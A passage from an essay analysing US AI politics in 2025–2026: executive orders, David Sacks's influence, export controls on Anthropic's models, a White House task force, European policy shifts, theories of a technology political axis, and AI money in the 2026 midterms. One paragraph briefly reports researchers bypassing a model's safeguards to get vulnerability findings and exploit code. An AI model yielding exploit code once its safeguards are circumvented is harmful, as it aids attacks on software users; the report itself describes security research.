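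Trump then tried to achieve some of the same results without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also brought back funding conditions similar to those Congress had declined to enact (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the order's purpose as ensuring that America "wins the AI race", and expected states to challenge any action that followed. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so much of its effect depended on the courts.

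An earlier draft had leaked in November and annoyed many in Congress, including Republicans, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The final version still called for a federal law to override state laws, but it exempted some subjects, such as child safety. Sacks was closely involved, and the order assigned his office to help draft that law.

Preempting state AI laws is an awkward cause for people who admire Hayek. Fifty states trying different rules would produce the knowledge that central planners lack, and e/acc's founders praise variety for much the same reason. Accelerationists can reply that a company sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state ends up regulating the whole country. That is a reasonable argument for one national rule, but that rule could be strict. Companies have a simpler reason to want a single set of light rules, so the order is better evidence of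 company influence than of accelerationist persuasion.

Trump's order didn't stop the states from regulating AI. Newsom had already signed Wiener's milder bill in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out the shutdown mechanism in SB-1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, having negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Opponents of regulation had probably helped to weaken both bills, but both became law.

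### Sacks after he left the White House

David Sacks is no longer AI czar. Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down and would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He had been a temporary government employee. Such employees may serve only 130 days, according to The Daily Signal, and Sacks had spread his out. The council's other members included Andreessen, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

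Two months later he showed he could influence policy without the title. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to it. Officials drafted an order under which developers could volunteer to show such models to the government up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start.

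*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks had called the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one official. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review might turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump, who told reporters that he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Axios concluded that "the accelerationists have won out" for the time being.

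Each explanation has some support here. Fortune (2026) calls Sacks a prominent AI accelerationist, and he used an accelerationist argument. Musk and Zuckerberg had models to sell, and Trump gave China as his reason. But OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026), so the industry was too divided to have bought a single outcome.

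The victory lasted twelve days, until Trump signed an order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found its text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) identifies two notable differences. The signed version added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult, and it cut the period of early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The telephone calls may have led to the shorter period, but the inspection was optional.

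The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough in cybersecurity to count as "covered". A clause states that the text does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing". Sacks continued his campaign afterwards. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports him saying on 8 June that America was only six to nine months ahead and that too much regulation could lose it the race.

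### When the government restricted two models

Four days after that interview, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Both used the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

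| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 12 June | The government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. |
| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. |
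| 30 June | The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. |

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem, though it also improved the safeguard that the researchers had bypassed.

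This is very hard to explain as the work of officials who believed that AI should advance as fast as possible. Company influence doesn't explain it well either. The industry had "bet heavily" on Trump, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), and some of its members now missed Biden's style of regulation. A rival might have welcomed Anthropic's troubles, but the government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later.

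Rivalry with China explains the controls better, but not completely. A White House official told TechCentral.ie that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary, Emil Michael, wanted to do everything possible to stop the technology "ending up in China", and controls on foreigners are an obvious way to do that. But these controls also applied to citizens of friendly countries and, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. If Anthropic was right about Kimi, the particular ability that worried officials was also already available in China.

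Rivalry with China can also justify almost any policy, which weakens it as an explanation. Trump postponed the May order because he feared losing ground to China. Some of his officials wanted controls in June because they feared China would get the technology, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that those controls might help Chinese companies win. Since the fear of China was present all along, it can't by itself explain why the policy changed within three weeks.

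The models' new abilities probably explain more of the change. In 2025 officials could treat dangerous AI as speculation, but Mythos could break into real software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who took the risk seriously and wanted the order signed. Officials could worry about the security of the government's own computers without accepting Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence.

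Personal hostility may also have played a part. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but thinks the administration's record of targeting its enemies gives people little reason to trust it. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that hostility was not the only reason.

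In the think tank's article, Conner calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". In a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) pointed out that because the framework was still secret, outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share them with other governments for testing. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened to OpenAI, which told customers that it was working with the government to reach a full launch and then waited for approval. But the experience of two companies over one summer is weak evidence for a lasting system.

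It is also very different from what either side had asked for. Accelerationists had wanted officials not to interfere, and the safety camp had wanted public standards. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that without a settled process the government would improvise under pressure. Sacks had feared that a voluntary review would grow into licensing, and he seems to have been right, though the government could have imposed the export controls under a separate legal power even if Trump had not signed the June order.

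### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration continued to sound accelerationist. In September Trump promised not to allow any slowdown in AI and called the fear that superintelligence could threaten humanity a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*. Sacks said that month that worry about AI was "becoming a panic", and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with AI companies. Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

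A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael; and Scott Kupor, formerly of Andreessen's firm. They adopted a charter that gives them until about mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. They discussed no new laws or rules, but they warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for reporting incidents such as hacks and jailbreaks.

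The task force also commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The council of science advisers that Sacks joined as co-chair in March, together with Andreessen and Zuckerberg, will write it. People who argued against the May order may therefore help decide how dangerous the government considers AI. If the report finds little to worry about, it will be hard to tell whether that is because of the evidence or the choice of advisers.

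Meanwhile, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may help the White House respond quickly to a dangerous model, but it also makes it easier for a president or a well-connected adviser to influence the tests.

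### Europe and Britain

European governments turned towards growth at about the same time, with far less help from accelerationists. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. That September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report on competitiveness that Europe was falling behind America and China, partly because of heavy regulation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025, and in November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to sixteen months.

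Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In January 2025 its new Labour government adopted a plan for AI-led growth written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the 2023 summit. In February it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. It also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, though the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities.

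Draghi and Clifford didn't need Nick Land or e/acc to conclude that a slow economy was a problem. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that American policy would have moved some way towards growth without Andreessen, because American companies lobby in Brussels and London too, and Vance had used his Paris speech to warn European governments against strict rules. The European changes were also milder. Nobody there repealed the main law or tried to stop local governments from regulating AI.

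### Records that could settle the question

The White House published the more than 10,000 comments it received on the Action Plan. A researcher could check how many proposals made only by accelerationists made it into the plan. If most of the accelerationist proposals in the plan also appeared in submissions from OpenAI, Google and the trade associations, company influence would be the better explanation. Lobbying disclosures show which firms paid to influence which bills, but they reveal little about what anyone said.

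The most useful documents on the 2026 decisions would be the drafts of the June order with each office's edits, the framework itself, and the Commerce Department's reasons for the export controls. The edits could show who asked for 30 days instead of 90. An intelligence assessment written before 12 June could show whether officials were already considering China or added it as a reason afterwards. Journalists can already request agency records, but agencies may withhold internal deliberations and classified material.

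White House records will take longer to become available. The public can begin requesting a president's papers five years after he leaves office, 2034 for Trump, and he can keep some of them closed for up to twelve years. Even then, a call log would show only that Sacks called on the morning of 21 May. Historians will probably need notes or testimony from the people who spoke to Trump to learn what changed his mind, and what changed it back by 2 June.

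## Is technology a political division separate from left and right?

Fights over AI policy often divide members of the same party. Republican governors helped defeat a moratorium that Trump's allies in Congress wanted, a Democratic governor vetoed a Democrat's safety bill, and Sacks and Bessent disagreed about the order of May 2026. FM-2030 and several later writers would say that people are dividing over technology itself. If they are right, a person's views on one technology should correlate strongly with their views on others and only weakly with their views on taxes or abortion.

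### Four ways to draw the line

Virginia Postrel, then the editor of Reason, made the best-known early case for a separate division in her book "The Future and Its Enemies" (1998). Her "dynamists" welcome an open-ended future that emerges from trial and error under a few general rules, an idea that owes much to Hayek. She divided their opponents, the "stasists", into reactionaries, who want to restore an earlier way of life, and technocrats, who accept change as long as experts direct it. Postrel observed that Pat Buchanan, a right-wing nationalist, and Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing campaigner against biotechnology, shared many fears.

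In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, the sociologist Steve Fuller predicted a "90-degree revolution". He thought that left and right were both uneasy alliances. The left combines technocrats with communitarians, who put local community first, and the right combines libertarians with traditionalists. Fuller expected the technocrats and libertarians to join forces as up-wingers, and the communitarians and traditionalists to become down-wingers. But he doubted that the up-wingers could win elections soon, because rich libertarians were trying to get away from the state while progressive technocrats depended on trade unions.

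Postrel and Fuller put technocrats on opposite sides. Operation Warp Speed, for example, is clearly up-wing in Fuller's terms, but Postrel's dynamists would have reason to be suspicious of a programme directed by officials. Her division is over who should direct change and his is over how much change people should want, so they can't both be describing the one real division over technology.

James Pethokoukis, an economic analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used FM-2030's terms in "The Conservative Futurist" (2023). In his usage, up-wingers expect growth and invention to solve more problems than they cause, while down-wingers worry more about limits and risks. He thinks America turned down-wing in the early 1970s, and he wants lighter regulation and more public money for research. His position is milder than FM-2030's and doesn't require wanting to live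 forever. The liberals Klein and Thompson agree with much of it.

In *A New Political Compass* (2025), the political scientist Dan Zimmer proposes a more radical division. He argues that left and right disagree about how to serve human beings, while two newer camps have transferred their loyalty to "Life" as a whole. The Up camp sees life as information processing, which could continue in machines and spread through space. The Down camp sees it as a web of interdependent systems that people should keep in balance. Zimmer arranges groups in seven positions along this Up-Down line. He places effective accelerationism at "Far Up", the position of those who would pursue technological transcendence "at whatever human cost". Mainstream transhumanism and the Future of Life Institute are "Up", green parties that oppose growth are "Down", and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is "Far Down".

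Zimmer's scale puts the Future of Life Institute next to e/acc, although the institute has campaigned for a pause in AI and a ban on superintelligence. This grouping makes some sense as a description of people's ultimate hopes, but it poorly predicts how they would vote on an AI bill. Zimmer also says that the scale applies only to people who have shifted their allegiance from humanity to Life, which most voters haven't done. Someone who opposes a data centre because it might raise her electricity bill is still thinking about human welfare, so she has no place on the scale.

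### Who gains and who decides

The main objection to all these schemes is that they leave out who controls a technology and who benefits from it. Thomas makes this objection to FM-2030 and extends it to "exit", the wish to escape limits. FM-2030 hoped everyone could do this, but Thomas thinks that for today's billionaires, with their rockets and underground bunkers, exit has become a way for a few people to escape the harmful effects of what they build.

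Two people may both want AI to do most of the world's work, one so that its owners can keep the profits and the other so that everyone can have a basic income. Both are up-wingers, but they would oppose each other when a parliament debated how to tax AI. Danks and FM-2030 ran into the same problem over property in 1974.

The objection is strong against FM-2030 and Fuller, who thought up and down would replace left and right. It is weaker against anyone who uses both axes, as Hughes did in 2002 and as Zimmer allows for most of his scale. The left/right axis also leaves out important disagreements, since it puts Hughes on the same side as Greens who would ban much of what he hopes for. Even Thomas, who prefers the down end, finds the up/down axis useful.

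### What technology founders believe

If technology were a separate political division, the people who build it might hold an unusual combination of views. Political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and journalist Gregory Ferenstein tested this in "Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites" (2019), often called the Stanford study. In 2017, they surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies and compared them with campaign donors, the general public and Stanford students.

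The founders were mostly Democrats and held liberal views on most subjects. They supported higher taxes on the rich, universal healthcare and free trade, and were liberal on social issues. But they resembled Republicans on regulation. They wanted unions to have less influence and government to interfere less with companies, and they were more likely than Democratic donors to think it fair for a company to raise prices when demand was high. Computer science students at Stanford partly shared this pattern, so people may bring these views to the industry instead of acquiring them there.

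Few rich Americans outside the technology industry combined support for higher taxes with opposition to regulating business and labour, which is evidence that left and right describe the industry badly. The support for higher taxes also counts against the idea that Silicon Valley is simply libertarian. But the opposition was to regulation of business and labour in general. A founder who dislikes rules for taxi apps may feel the same about rules for restaurants, and may have no strong opinion about embryo editing or nuclear power. The findings therefore show a distinctive view of markets, which is not quite the same as a distinctive view of technology.

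The survey was also done before companies sold powerful AI and before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, so it can't show how many founders have moved right since. Founders who answered it may differ from those who ignored it. Still, the result helps explain how founders could move right. A founder who agrees with Democrats about most things may leave them if regulation becomes the issue that matters most to his company.

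### What the public wants

Americans differ less by party over AI than over most political subjects. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats, probably partly because of who was president.

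The first of the two conditions therefore holds fairly well for AI rules, because it is hard to predict from a voter's party whether they want any. But an issue divides voters only if there are many people on each side. When four-fifths of the public give the same answer, the disagreement is mostly between the public and some companies and politicians. It is also easy to favour safety in a survey that doesn't mention a specific rule or its downsides.

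By 2026 the subject had become more important to voters. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from that November in which 56% of respondents said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter afraid of human extinction and a voter afraid of a higher water bill could give the same answer.

To test the second condition, researchers would have to ask the same people about technologies such as nuclear power, genetically modified food, driverless cars and embryo editing, as well as AI, and check whether their answers correlate after controlling for party, age and education. The views of prominent people suggest that these answers often don't correlate. Yudkowsky wants medicines approved faster and superintelligence banned, and Wiener wants more building and stricter rules for AI companies.

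### Who paid for the 2026 campaign

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI money played a large part. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose others, according to Fortune (2025). It favored light regulation and a single national law instead of state laws. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that $75 million of this came from four people. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

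Its main rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and also ran one arm for each party. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, but such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million.

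Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, wanted to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who took it. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI workers and teachers' unions, and a former member of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helped lead Tomorrow Together. Gage calls these groups AI populists because they object mainly to who controls AI.

Published totals for this money range from under $50 million to more than $180 million, mostly because they count different things. The highest, in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), is the amount that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while Leading the Future's report to the Federal Election Commission shows that the super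 PAC itself received $50.3 million in that period. Both figures can be right because the larger one includes nonprofits. Nonprofits don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can check only the smaller figure.

The groups also pass money to each other. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big, its arm for Democrats, and American Mission, its arm for Republicans, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding these payments to what the two arms spent on advertising would count the same dollars twice.

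The most useful figure is the groups' spending for and against candidates. Two of Leading the Future's arms spent $36 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses official filings up to 11 November. A third arm had spent another $2.5 million by 1 December, bringing the total to about $38.5 million. Citation Needed gives a similar figure, $37.6 million.

AI super PACs probably spent about $80 million in total, with slightly more than half coming from the safety and populist groups. Gage reports a total of $72.3 million, including only $27.9 million for the industry's side. PaidForPolitics gives the same $27.9 million for spending in support of candidates, but lists another $8.2 million spent against one. Gage probably leaves out that $8.2 million, and adding it brings the total to $80.5 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in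 South Carolina*, reports $79 million across 68 seats. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, gives $48 million for the safety side by mid-October, but that includes gifts from individuals.

This was a lot of money for a new subject, but the AI groups' share of outside spending was only around 2%. Outside groups spent about $4 billion on the House and Senate races that had results by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*.

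### The Bores primary

The $8.2 million went to opposing Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. An early advertisement against him said that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Sledge found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against him. PaidForPolitics later put the total at $23.2 million, including $15 million from Public First, which was more than half of what Public First's arms spent on candidates in the whole election.

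Bores lost his race for Congress in June, so Leading the Future won its largest fight while spending about half as much as the other side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Its aim may have been to frighten other politicians. The cryptocurrency industry had spent heavily against its critics in 2024, and many candidates became more careful about what they said. This time the threat also prompted donations to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating because he didn't want politicians to feel "like they can't say anything". Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because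 OpenAI employees objected.

### Party and technology in the results

In November the AI groups' results followed party much more closely than policy. The table uses Gage's list of results.

| Source of the money | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | Won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district | Won in safe seats; lost the South Carolina Senate race, Montana's 1st and North Carolina's 1st |
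| Public First (stronger safeguards) | Won in California's 11th, Colorado's 8th, Ohio's 7th and Pennsylvania's 7th | Won the Nebraska Senate race; lost in Alabama's 2nd, Florida's 25th, and Texas's 9th and 35th |

The race in Florida's 25th district is the most revealing because the industry supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. If voters had been choosing between light and strict AI rules, Singer should have benefited, but Moskowitz won. A single race proves little, but this one fits the pattern in the rest of the table.

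Republicans in general lost heavily that year. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), described "landslide Republican losses". Only 3% or 4% of the general-election money from the main super PACs for congressional Republicans backed winners, compared with 91% and 100% for their Democratic counterparts. Leading the Future backed three Republicans in competitive races, and all three lost, but a group with no opinion about AI would very probably have lost with them too.

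The same caution applies to the populists' success. Gage reports that all eleven of their targets lost, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, is a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and the wave can't explain his defeat. Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco is also hard to credit to the wave, because the seat was safely Democratic in any year. These two races are better evidence that opposing the AI industry can help a Democrat among Democratic voters, though both candidates had long records on other subjects.

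The campaigns gave voters little chance to choose on the issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that most advertisements from AI super PACs did not explicitly mention AI. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains this kind of spending as a way for an industry to make its record look better by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway.

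### Forty votes out of forty-one

Voters had a more direct choice on data centres, and they sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost twenty of these measures were in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. One party's voters alone can't have produced such lopsided results.

The measures don't come from a random sample of towns, because people are most likely to organise a vote where a project is already unpopular. They also concerned the use of land, water and electricity in particular places. A resident might use AI every day and still not want a building the size of an airport next to her house. *Abundance* describes the same difficulty in getting local consent for anything large. A vote against a project therefore doesn't show that the voter supports a pause in AI research, or is a down-winger with a settled dislike of technology.

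In South Carolina, though, the local issue did reach a national race. Leading the Future's arms spent $4.8 million there on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. One arm spent $2.5 million, according to Transformer, and another spent $2.3 million, according to PaidForPolitics. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname may have helped Andrews, but she also benefited from running as a Democrat in 2026.

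### Allies with different reasons

The opposition to AI companies includes people who agree about very little else. In an interview that Zimmer quotes, Steve Bannon called the technology billionaires "super-progressive liberals" and complained that they see an ordinary person as "just a digital serf". Left-wing critics also think these billionaires have too much power, but see them as allies of Trump. Both groups can oppose the same data centre. They would find it much harder to write a law together, because many on the left want stronger unions or public ownership, while Bannon's side wants to protect the nation, the family and traditional religion.

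The safety camp courts both parties because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party can usually supply alone. Public First therefore put Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, in charge of one arm and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, in charge of the other. Leading the Future makes the same argument about 60 votes. Its arms spent roughly $11.5 million supporting Democrats and $18.8 million supporting Republicans.

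The populists think this is a mistake. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the Republican leadership was at odds with most Americans and that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly". Some Democrats replied that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate. If Thomas's strategy works, AI may become an ordinary party issue, much as the environment did. Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act with support from both parties, but a generation later party was a good predictor of voters' views on environmental regulation. The 2026 results make a similar split over AI more likely, because nearly all the Republicans whom the safety camp helped in contested races lost.

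### One axis, two or several factions

A single up/down axis fits badly because it puts e/acc near the people who want to ban superintelligence and has no good place for a voter who likes her phone but dislikes data centres. Two axes, one for economics and one for technology, work better because they separate Andreessen from Srnicek, who both want more automation, and Bannon from Hughes, who both distrust technology billionaires. But two axes still reduce each person's views on technology to one general attitude, and many of the people who care most about AI treat AI as an exception.

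For present AI policy, a list of factions is the most useful description. Gage names six:

| Faction | What it mainly wants | Ties to the parties | Part in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Rapid development and one light national law | Funds both, closer to Republicans | Leading the Future |
| AI Safety | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Courts both | Public First |
| AI Populists | Less corporate control over AI | Democratic | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
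| MAGA Populists | Protection from large technology companies | Republican | Voters against data centres |
| AI Ethics | Action on present harms, such as biased algorithms | Mostly on the left | No spending on candidates |
| Pragmatists | Bills that can pass and work | Both | No spending on candidates |

This list predicts alliances on a given question better than either kind of axis does. On a law to override state AI rules, nearly everyone else opposes the Tech Right. On a ban on superintelligence, some MAGA Populists join the safety camp, while people in AI Ethics may regard the subject as a distraction. On data centres, both kinds of populist oppose the Tech Right, and many people in the safety camp have little to say.

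The list has a weakness too, because someone can always add another faction when a prediction fails. It covers only activists and donors in one country in one year. Gage runs a progressive institute, and members of the Tech Right might not accept her name for them, since Brockman's network also supported more than fifteen Democrats. The factions may not last either. A serious AI accident could unite several of them, and a vote on a national AI law would force members of Congress who have so far courted every faction to choose between them.
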